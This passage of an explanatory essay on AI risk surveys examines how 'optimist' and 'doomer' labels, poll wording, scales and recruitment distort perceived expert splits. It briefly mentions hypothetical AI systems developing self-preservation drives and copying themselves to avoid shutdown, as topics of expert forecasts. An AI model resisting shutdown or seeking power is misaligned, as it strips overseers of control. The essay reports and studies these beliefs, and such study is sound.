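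Some members of the public also see a serious risk from AI without wanting a pause. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent wanted a pause in the development of advanced AI, while 31 percent wanted to continue. At least 15 percent therefore saw at least a moderate risk and did not choose a pause. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that across the six countries in the poll, 55 to 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk and 45 to 51 percent wanted a pause. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue. Almost half of these voters said that the United States should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

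Poll results also depend on how the policy is worded. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 55 percent thought slowing AI would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. A Data for Progress poll described a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence, and 68 percent of likely voters supported it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. Someone who wants slower progress may not support a pause, and someone who supports a pause until there are rules may not support a permanent ban. A critic who wants no restrictions might call all of them doomers.

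### How far credence and policy go together

Credence probably has some effect on policy. Waiting can at most remove the whole risk, so delay is never worth more than p(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 9, delay is worth at most 0.1 to a person at 1 percent and at most 5 to a person at 50 percent. A low credence therefore limits how much delay is worth, but delay may be worth nothing even at a high credence.

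Bostrom's assumptions make the connection stronger. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so roughly 7.5 percent of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose success would lengthen life so much that all that matters is the share of today's people who reach superintelligence and survive it. That share is 1 − p without the delay and 0.925 × (1 − p′) with it.

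A person who puts the risk at 5 percent should then oppose the delay even if it removed all the danger, because expected survival would be 92.5 percent with the delay and 95 percent without it. A person at 25 percent should support the delay if it would bring the risk below about 19 percent. For a person at 90 percent, lowering the risk by less than one percentage point is enough to justify the delay, since most of the people who died during it would probably have died in the catastrophe anyway. Two people who agree about what matters and how fast safety research advances can therefore want opposite policies only because they estimate the risk differently.

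In practice people disagree about those other things as well, which weakens the relation. The published survey totals don't show how strong it is. If everyone who wanted a pause in Politico's poll also saw at least a moderate risk, then 76 percent of the Americans who saw such a risk wanted a pause (48 ÷ 63), and none of the rest did. If the two answers were unrelated, 48 percent of each group wanted one. The real figures are presumably somewhere in between. Someone could measure the relation for AI researchers, at least roughly, because AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers to its 2023 survey.

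The link between a person's risk estimate and their policy view is probably strongest at the extremes. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone will seldom want to speed it up, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would need another reason to slow it down. The estimate is a much weaker guide to what a person wants when it falls between about 10 and 50 percent, as it does for Amodei, Hubinger and most of the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026. Readers will usually learn more by finding out whether the person thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, and who they think would have to take part in it.

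## How to test a claim that experts are split into two camps

In the "AI Optimists" dispute of 2023, one participant denied that experts had divided into optimists and pessimists, while another thought the division was obvious. Neither said what kind of division they meant. A claim that experts are split can mean that their opinions differ widely, that their opinions form two clusters with few people in between, or that each side overestimates how far the other's views are from its own, which is called false polarization.

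Any one of these claims can be true without the others. If a hundred people give estimates spread evenly from 1 to 100 percent, they differ widely but form no clusters. If half of them say 4 percent and the other half say 6, they form two clusters that hardly differ. If those who say 4 percent also believe the other half would say 60, they greatly overestimate a small disagreement.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Two experts with very different estimates are enough to show that opinions differ widely. Field introduces his survey of AI experts with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. To show that experts form two clusters, a researcher also needs everyone else's answers, because two people at the ends of a range don't show how many are in the middle. To find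 false polarization, a researcher has to ask people for their own estimates and their guesses about the other side's, then compare those guesses with the other side's actual estimates.

### Cutting a group at the median

Quartiles are the three values that divide a set of answers into four equal groups. Hanania reports the quartiles for AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of AI researchers as 1, 10 and 25 percent. Portfolio's figures confirm the upper two, but the 1 percent figure comes only from Hanania.

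Suppose a journalist calls everyone below the median an optimist and everyone above it a pessimist. The median optimist's estimate is then the lower quartile, 1 percent, and the median pessimist's is the upper quartile, 25 percent. The journalist could truthfully write that the typical pessimist thinks the danger is 25 times as great as the typical optimist does, and most readers would imagine two camps with a wide gap between them.

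The cut would produce this result even if there were no gap. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres in many countries. If the men in such a country are split at the median height, the typical man in the taller half is about 9 centimetres taller than the typical man in the shorter half. Yet there is no gap between the halves, because more men are near the median than near any other height.

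The effect is larger for estimates of the chance of extinction, which range over several powers of ten. In a 2022 chart that Hanania discusses, experts' estimates ran from 0.1 to 100 percent and were spread roughly evenly on a log scale, where the step from 0.1 to 1 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If they had been spread perfectly evenly, the median would have been about 3 percent, and the typical estimate would have been about 0.6 percent in the lower half and 18 percent in the upper half. That 32-fold difference is larger than the one in the 2024 survey, even though there would have been no gap anywhere in the estimates.

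Quartiles can't settle whether there is a gap. Imagine two groups of seven people:

| Group | Estimates, in percent | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.1, 1, 4, 10, 16, 25, 50 | 1, 10, 25 |
| Two clusters | 1, 1, 1, 10, 25, 25, 25 | 1, 10, 25 |

Only the second group has two camps, but the two groups would look identical in a report that gave only the quartiles. A reader needs a chart of all the answers, where two camps would appear as two peaks with a low stretch between them. Some peaks appear only because people like round numbers. A chart of p(doom) figures will usually have peaks at 5 and 10 and almost nothing at 7, but this doesn't make the people at 5 a faction. Some people also say 50 percent to mean they have no idea.

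The same check works for policy. According to Portfolio, 34 percent of researchers in the 2024 survey said faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34 percent said slower progress would. But 29 percent preferred the current speed, so a headline about an even split would leave out a middle group nearly as large as either of the other two. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024, which is still small.

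### Percentage points and log-odds

The distance between two estimates depends on the scale. In percentage points, the median researcher, at 10 percent, is nearer to the typical optimist than to the typical pessimist, because 10 is 9 points from 1 and 15 points from 25. In log-odds the order is reversed. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

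log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |

On this scale, the median researcher, at 10 percent, is much closer to the pessimist at 25 percent (a distance of 1.1) than to the optimist at 1 percent (a distance of 2.4).

Percentage points are the right scale for consequences, because each extra point adds the same amount to the expected loss. Raising a probability estimate from 10 percent to 25 therefore increases the expected loss more than raising it from 1 percent to 10.

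Log-odds are better for questions about evidence and persuasion. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor equal to how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The typical optimist would need evidence with a factor of 11 to move from 1 percent to the median researcher's 10 percent, but the median researcher would need a factor of only 3 to move to the typical pessimist's 25 percent.

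Log-odds can be misleading when the probabilities are tiny. One in a million and one in a billion are as far apart in log-odds as 0.1 percent and 50 percent, but hardly anyone has good grounds for choosing between the first two, and the choice would rarely affect a decision. People who answer exactly zero can't be placed on the scale, so an analyst must leave them out or make up a number for them.

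The scale can even change the number of peaks. A shallow dip between two peaks may disappear on another scale, although a range that contains no answers stays empty on any scale. For example, estimates that form one very broad peak around 50 percent in log-odds can form two peaks in percentage points, near 0 and near 100, because the percentage scale squeezes everything below 1 percent or above 99 percent into a narrow strip. A claim about two clusters is much safer if they appear on both scales.

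### How labels can widen the gap people see

Putting things into named groups can distort people's judgment of how far apart they are. In 1963 the psychologists Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, one at a time. The lines ranged from about 16 to 23 centimetres, each about 5 percent longer than the next shortest. For some participants, the four shorter lines always had the letter A beside them and the four longer ones had B. Others saw the same lines with letters unrelated to length, or with no letters.

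The longest A line and the shortest B line differed by about 0.9 centimetres. People who saw the meaningful letters judged the difference to be about twice as large, while the other participants did not exaggerate it in the same way. The original experiment gave much weaker evidence that the letters also made lines within a class look more alike, though textbooks often say they did. Olivier Corneille and colleagues revisited the experiment in 2002 and found that the labels distorted people's judgments more when they had to answer in an unfamiliar unit of length. This matters for p(doom) because few people have practised estimating the probability of extinction.

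People on opposing sides of a political issue can also overestimate how much they disagree. For a 1995 paper, Robert Robinson, Dacher Keltner, Andrew Ward and Lee Ross asked American students for their own views and their guesses about the views of people on each side. One study was about abortion. Another was about the Howard Beach case, in which a white mob in New York chased a black man onto a highway, where a car killed him. The two sides disagreed, but by less than the students thought.

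Jacob Westfall and colleagues (2015) looked for the same error in more than 30 years of national surveys from the American National Election Studies. People consistently overestimated the distance between Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes. The error was larger among people who identified strongly with a party or held extreme views, and when people were judging the opposing party. Part of the measured error may come from the surveys' wording, which asks people to place "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party" on a scale. Some people may have been thinking of politicians, who are further apart than ordinary voters.

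Nobody appears to have tested whether "optimist" and "doomer" make the AI debate look more divided than it is. Field describes "doomer" as name-calling, but his survey measures what experts believe, not how the names affect people's judgment. The idea is therefore an inference from findings about lines and political parties. It is plausible because the labels divide a continuous quantity in two, as the letters A and B did. But people who follow the debate closely often see a number along with the label, and they may just remember the number.

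Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing two groups the same list of people with estimates from 2 to 60 percent, and putting "optimist" or "doomer" beside each name for only one group. The next day, they could ask everyone to recall the estimates. If the labels have the same effect as the letters did, the group that saw them should remember a wider gap between the most worried optimist and the least worried doomer.

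Anyone who measures false polarization about AI also has to choose a scale, and the choice can affect which side looks more mistaken about the other. Suppose the typical optimist says 2 percent and the typical pessimist says 30 percent. The optimists guess that pessimists say 80 percent, and the pessimists guess that optimists say 0.1 percent. The optimists are off by 50 percentage points and the pessimists by about 2, but in log-odds the optimists are off by 2.2 and the pessimists by 3.0.

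### Field's two worldviews

Field's 2025 survey is some evidence that experts form two camps. He emailed it to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the work. The paper has "P(doom)" in its title but reports no probabilities. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked for answers that tended to occur together.

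Field found two groups of beliefs, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They preferred to build AGI sooner. People who held the second view tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives such as self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

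But beliefs can form two clusters without the people who hold them splitting into two groups. Height and weight go together, yet most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. Field's totals show that the views overlap. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, which belongs to the tool view, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, which belongs to the agent view. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements (43 + 77 − 100). A person can think that others exaggerate a danger and still want researchers to work on it.

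The links between beliefs may also be weak. Field connects two beliefs in his chart if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The answers are less spread out than a sharp division would produce. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.4 if they had spread evenly over the five options. For the nine statements, it was between 1.03 and 1.32. This doesn't rule out milder camps, because an equal division between "agree" and "disagree" would give a standard deviation of 1.

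The clearest divide in the survey is between safety researchers and everyone else. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers' average was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. On whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71. These are large differences on a five-point scale. But the safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), so they probably come from just seven people, most of them from one fellowship. The gap may well exist in the wider field, but we can't estimate its size from so few people.

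Field and colleagues found another divide in their interviews with 25 leading researchers. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading AI companies that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. The interviewees agreed that AI agents would first become better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but their predictions diverged after that. The difference between the two workplaces seems real, but it concerns only one part of the forecast. It also does not fit a division between "optimists" and "doomers" very well, since someone at an AI company who expects explosive growth could be hopeful or terrified about it.

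Field thinks that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the scepticism in his survey. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of those who knew less about it. He also asked about instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People more familiar with this theory tended to be less likely to believe that risks are overstated, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.23). The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about such ideas.

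Field tested whether reading changes minds by having respondents read one of three short texts about the dangers of technology, or an ordinary news story about AI, and then rate the statements again. They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. That conclusion seems too strong, because only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading probably wouldn't change many experts' minds anyway.

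The survey also found agreement between groups one might expect to disagree. Only 17 percent of respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry agreed with this even less (1.86 on average) than safety researchers did (2.14). Fifty-seven percent thought that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about, and this belief had little connection with respondents' other beliefs.

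### Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people eight weeks to change their minds, compared with Field's five minutes. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

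The institute chose the "skeptics" from participants in its 2022 tournament who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. It found the "concerned" participants mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. It expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays tiny or fewer than a million people are alive.

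| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest estimates at the start | 0.0000001% and 3% | 4% and 65% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
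| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Participants argued on an online forum and held a one-to-one video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. On each call, the two summarised each other's positions and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. The skeptics read essays on AI risk beforehand, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so false polarization, at least about the arguments, does not fully explain the disagreement.

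The two groups' estimates barely converged. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only about 8 percent in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

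Small changes in belief may be normal in this kind of study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone involved had changed their mind, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Many in the last group thought the work had refined both theories without showing either was right.

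The forecasters had hoped to find questions that would be answered before 2030 and settle their disagreement, and considered about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

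Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and would have been more persuaded by a real demonstration of an AI seeking power. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect colleagues they trust to respond to good evidence, but relying on colleagues this way would also make it harder for anyone to change their mind first.

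The groups agreed about more than their median probabilities of catastrophe suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at most intellectual work by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities to a set of very bad outcomes within a thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups may therefore disagree mainly about timing. But the thousand-year question also counted outcomes much milder than extinction, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the wider range of outcomes.

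The name "skeptic" also poorly described how these people felt about the risk. One said that a 1 percent risk was a high one for the group, and another objected to leaving the term "risk-concerned" to the other side. A third thought that policies should be the same whether the chance of losing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Whether the recruitment created the split

The gap between the two starting medians is not evidence that experts in general form two camps, because the institute looked for people below 1 percent and people it expected to be above 10 percent, and left out everyone in between. A study that recruited only men under 165 centimetres and over 185 centimetres would find two distinct groups in any country.

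The survey of AI researchers gives a rough idea of how many people these cut-offs exclude. If its lower quartile is 1 percent, at least 75 percent of researchers gave 1 percent or more. Since 51 percent gave 10 percent or more, at least 24 percent gave an answer from 1 percent to just under 10. People who answered exactly 10 would have been left out too. The survey question was broader and had no end date, so the figures for the institute's question would differ, but there are clearly many people in the middle.

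Choosing participants this way was reasonable, because Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why people with very different estimates disagree, and they state openly how they did it. The recruitment does not fully explain why the two groups stayed so far apart after weeks of discussion, but it may have contributed. The institute wanted concerned participants who could present their view clearly, and such people may be less willing than most to give it up. Belonging to a named group that faced an opposing one might also discourage people from changing their minds, although the study had no unlabelled group for comparison.

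Even these hand-picked groups were less uniform than their names suggest, and which one looked more united depended on the scale. At the start, the skeptics' estimates were all within 3 percentage points of each other, while the concerned group's spanned 61 points. In log-odds, the skeptics' estimates spanned 17 units, about three times the distance between the two groups' medians, while the concerned group's spanned less than 4.

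There was no wide gap between the groups either. The most worried skeptic began at 3 percent and the least worried concerned participant at 4 percent. By the end these figures were 2 and 2.4 percent, so on either scale the most worried skeptic was much closer to the least worried concerned participant than to the median skeptic.

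## How to test a claim that a group agrees

In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the "skeptics" gave first estimates ranging from one in a billion to 3 percent. The labels "AI researchers", "safety leaders" and "doomers" cover just as much variety. When a writer gives everyone under such a label one opinion ("researchers fear", "doomers want"), readers can't see how many of them hold it. To test the claim, a reader needs to know whom the writer counted, what statement those people agreed to, and how far apart their estimates were.

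Press coverage of a 2022 survey is a good case to practise on. IFLScience reported that a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe on par with nuclear war this century. The figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed people who publish on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It had 327 eligible respondents, about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who had published enough to qualify. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the field's professional association.

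The sentence was weaker than the coverage suggested. Thirty-six percent of those who took a side agreed, at least weakly, that it was "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could cause such a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both agree with that. The survey didn't collect probabilities, so we don't know how much estimates varied within the 36 percent. IFLScience also described the statement as being about AGI, but the statement didn't mention AGI.

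Other features of the wording probably lowered the figure. Some respondents thought all-out nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 percent underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That may be right, but some of the additional researchers would be worried about something much less severe than the catastrophe in the headline.

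### What signatories of the 2023 statement agreed to

The best-known agreement in this debate is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement contains no probability, date or policy. The Center kept it short to make it easier for people to voice such concerns and to let them see how many experts shared them.

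A person can sign the statement with a very low p(doom). A 1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent amounts to about 30 million, which is close to the higher estimates for Covid-19. Anyone who sets priorities by expected deaths could reasonably put either risk alongside pandemics, provided they think people can reduce it.

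The signatories' published estimates are far apart. Two months after the statement, Dario Amodei put the risk of things going wrong at 10 or 20 percent. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) gives a figure of over 80 percent for Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, signed too, but in September 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that the talk of existential risk was "a completely bonkers distraction". Either he had changed his mind within four months or he thought the statement committed him to very little.

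They also disagree about policy. In March 2023 Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025 Bengio, Russell and Hinton signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three companies, signed the extinction statement but neither of these calls. The two calls for specific restrictions are therefore much better evidence of whether Bengio and Altman agree about what to do than the statement they both signed.

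The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself. In its headline, top AI scientists warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which could easily mean that the two risks are equally large. The signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority, and someone could think nuclear war ten times as likely as extinction from AI and still sign.

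The Center confirmed signatures on the statement by email or through personal contact, so the signatories did put their names to the claim that extinction from AI is a serious enough possibility to act on. Their signatures show that this worry isn't limited to outsiders or cranks. But the list can't show what share of experts agree, because people who refused to sign and people who were never asked are both missing from it. Estimating that share requires a survey with a defined sample.

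### Agreement that comes from the guest list

A survey can also find agreement because of how its respondents were chosen. The published results of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security list several areas of broad consensus, including that AI safety is now short of talented people rather than money. In the survey's clearest result, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted people working on existential risk to put more resources into preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state.

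A participant in the forum discussion objected to how the organisers had reached this result. The organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of people with similar ideas. Before polling them, the organisers recommended memos by some of the cluster's most central members, and several of those memos argued for this priority. The participant disliked the "echo chamber" effect of presenting the result as agreement among the field's leaders, and guessed that the cluster represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

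Under that guess, if 73 percent (43 ÷ 59) of the cluster wants more work on human takeovers, the share in the whole field could be as low as 22 percent, if nobody outside the cluster agrees, or as high as 92 percent, if everybody does.

One of the organisers agreed that the group was selected in this way, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the memos had influenced people less than the objection implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos only at the beginning and then ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions beforehand, and the organiser believed, without full data, that many had answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser's main impression from the survey was that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

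Another participant objected that many people who care about existential risk do not belong to the cluster in question. They named five other clusters: MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the Summit. The participant thought a better test was whether the organisers had invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score.

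The organiser's reply addresses the concern about the memos much better than the one about the invitations, because even people who answer before reading anything were chosen by someone. However, the selection did not produce agreement about the size of the risk, since estimates ran from 5 to 95 percent. A writer can make any group look unanimous by setting the threshold at its lowest answer. Here, a journalist could truthfully report that the leaders unanimously put the risk at 5 percent or more.

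An average can also hide disagreement. Respondents rated whether to spend more or less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while people who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. The overall mean was −0.14, which is close to what you would see if the whole group were content with current spending.

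### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Michael and colleagues also tested whether NLP researchers knew how much their field agreed. After each set of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing from five bands (0 to 20 percent, 20 to 40, and so on).

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
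| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Future NLP research will be good for the world on balance | 87% | 71% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

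On average, the respondents were almost exactly right about their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe. Their large mistakes were about other subjects, above all scaling, where they thought nearly half the field supported a view that was in fact unpopular. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling may not have reflected what most researchers thought. Respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought NLP was good for the world, which leads Michael and colleagues to suspect that pessimistic voices were overrepresented in public.

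An average can be accurate even when the individual answers are not. If 55 percent of respondents had chosen the lowest band (midpoint 10) and the rest had chosen 60 to 80 percent (midpoint 70), the average would have been 37, but nobody would have been close to the truth. Across all the statements, even the most accurate group of respondents was off by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and those who were completely confident in their predictions were the least accurate, at 20.9. Some of this error comes from the width of the bands.

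It may also be easier to guess the views of one's own field than those of another. In a forum discussion of the results, one commenter interested in alignment had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously and to find a catastrophe plausible. This is only one person, but such a mistake could make safety researchers feel more isolated than they are.

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, used a similar method with about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe how respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves and then for "the community as a whole". They predicted accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they were wrong about several other things:

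- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that the community did.
- They generally thought that alignment research was compatible with making AI more capable, but expected the community to see the two as incompatible.
- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.
- They were more hopeful than they expected each other to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

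The last result matters most for the labels because it suggests that alignment researchers overestimated their own community's pessimism. Still, respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

A companion survey of about 250 people in the effective altruism movement found the same kind of error. Asked how promising they found work on AI risk, from 1 to 5, they gave it 3.84 on average but predicted that others would give it 4.43. They overestimated the movement's enthusiasm for this work, as do outsiders who assume that effective altruists care about AI above all else.

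Some of these gaps might not be misjudgments. AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through forum posts, and one commenter suspected that they were more junior than the people readers would picture. Berg and colleagues asked for predictions about the whole community but compared them with the sample's answers. If senior researchers did expect AGI sooner, respondents could have been right about the community and still appeared wrong. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. This makes the sample more credible, but doesn't show that it was representative of the community.

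Both surveys are now dated. The first took place before the release of ChatGPT and the second before two years of rapid progress, and nobody appears to have repeated either since. The nearest thing is a complaint from a 2025 survey of AI researchers that a wide range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", according to Tech Brew. The survey's results do show varied opinions, but showing that anyone was mistaken about those opinions would have required asking people to predict the results.

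### "Even the optimists"

People who want others to take the danger seriously sometimes argue that even the optimists give a 10 or 25 percent chance of disaster. The word "even" implies that optimists are the people least likely to say this, so everyone else must be at least as worried.

Grace and colleagues made a careful version of this argument in their January 2024 survey of AI researchers. They named the group, defined its "net optimists" and reported that about 48 percent of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, which means slightly more than half gave a lower figure. The sentence "Even the optimists see a 5 percent chance of extinction" would have left out who was surveyed, who counted as an optimist and how many of them gave that answer.

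William MacAskill's description of himself as optimistic at 10 to 20 percent is easier to misuse. Someone who repeats it as "even the optimists put the risk at 10 percent or more" is right only if readers understand whose optimists they are. The surveys give very different answers for different groups:

| Group | A typical optimist (lower quartile) | The median | A typical pessimist (upper quartile) |
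|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1% | 10% | 25% |

Among the safety leaders, the argument works for the 10 percent figure but not for 25 percent, which is their median. Among AI researchers, it fails for both figures, because their typical optimist says 1 percent and their typical pessimist says 25 percent. The superforecasters' median is lower still, at 0.38 percent. Readers who take "the optimists" to mean the most optimistic experts anywhere will overestimate those experts' p(doom) many times over.

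Amodei's p(doom) is 25 percent, which is too high to make him an optimist by that measure. The phrase "even an optimist like Amodei" is accurate only if "optimist" means someone who thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.

Naming the group removes the ambiguity but not the selection bias, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom go into AI safety. Citing optimists in the safety community can show that its members agree the danger is worth working on, but their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is real. The argument is more persuasive when it cites AI researchers, since most of them went into the field for other reasons.

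### When "doomer" makes a common view look fringe

"Doomer" can create the opposite illusion by suggesting a small group with extreme beliefs, as it did when critics called the backers of Scott Wiener's bill "AI doomers" and when David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The size of the group depends on what a person has to believe to belong to it.

If a "doomer" is anyone with a p(doom) of at least 10 percent, the supposed fringe includes a narrow majority of AI researchers, and even at 25 percent it includes about a quarter of them. Doomers seem to be rare only if the word means someone who thinks that extinction is nearly certain or that resistance is pointless. When people use the broad meaning to decide who is a doomer and the narrow one to describe what doomers are like, a researcher who says 10 percent seems to share a fatalist's beliefs, although she thinks humanity will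 very probably survive.

People can also use the same switch to make alarm look more common than it is. A campaigner could announce that half of AI researchers are doomers and let the audience assume that those researchers agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky. But about half of these supposed doomers put the risk from 10 to just under 25 percent, while Yudkowsky puts it above 90. Still, so many researchers give 10 percent or more that a critic can't dismiss their view just by calling it marginal, though the researchers could be wrong.

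## How to state a position more exactly

The surest way to avoid the ambiguity of "doomer" is to replace the word with the probability the person assigns to a specific event within a specific time span. A percentage without the event and time span is almost as ambiguous as the label.

### A number, an event and a time span

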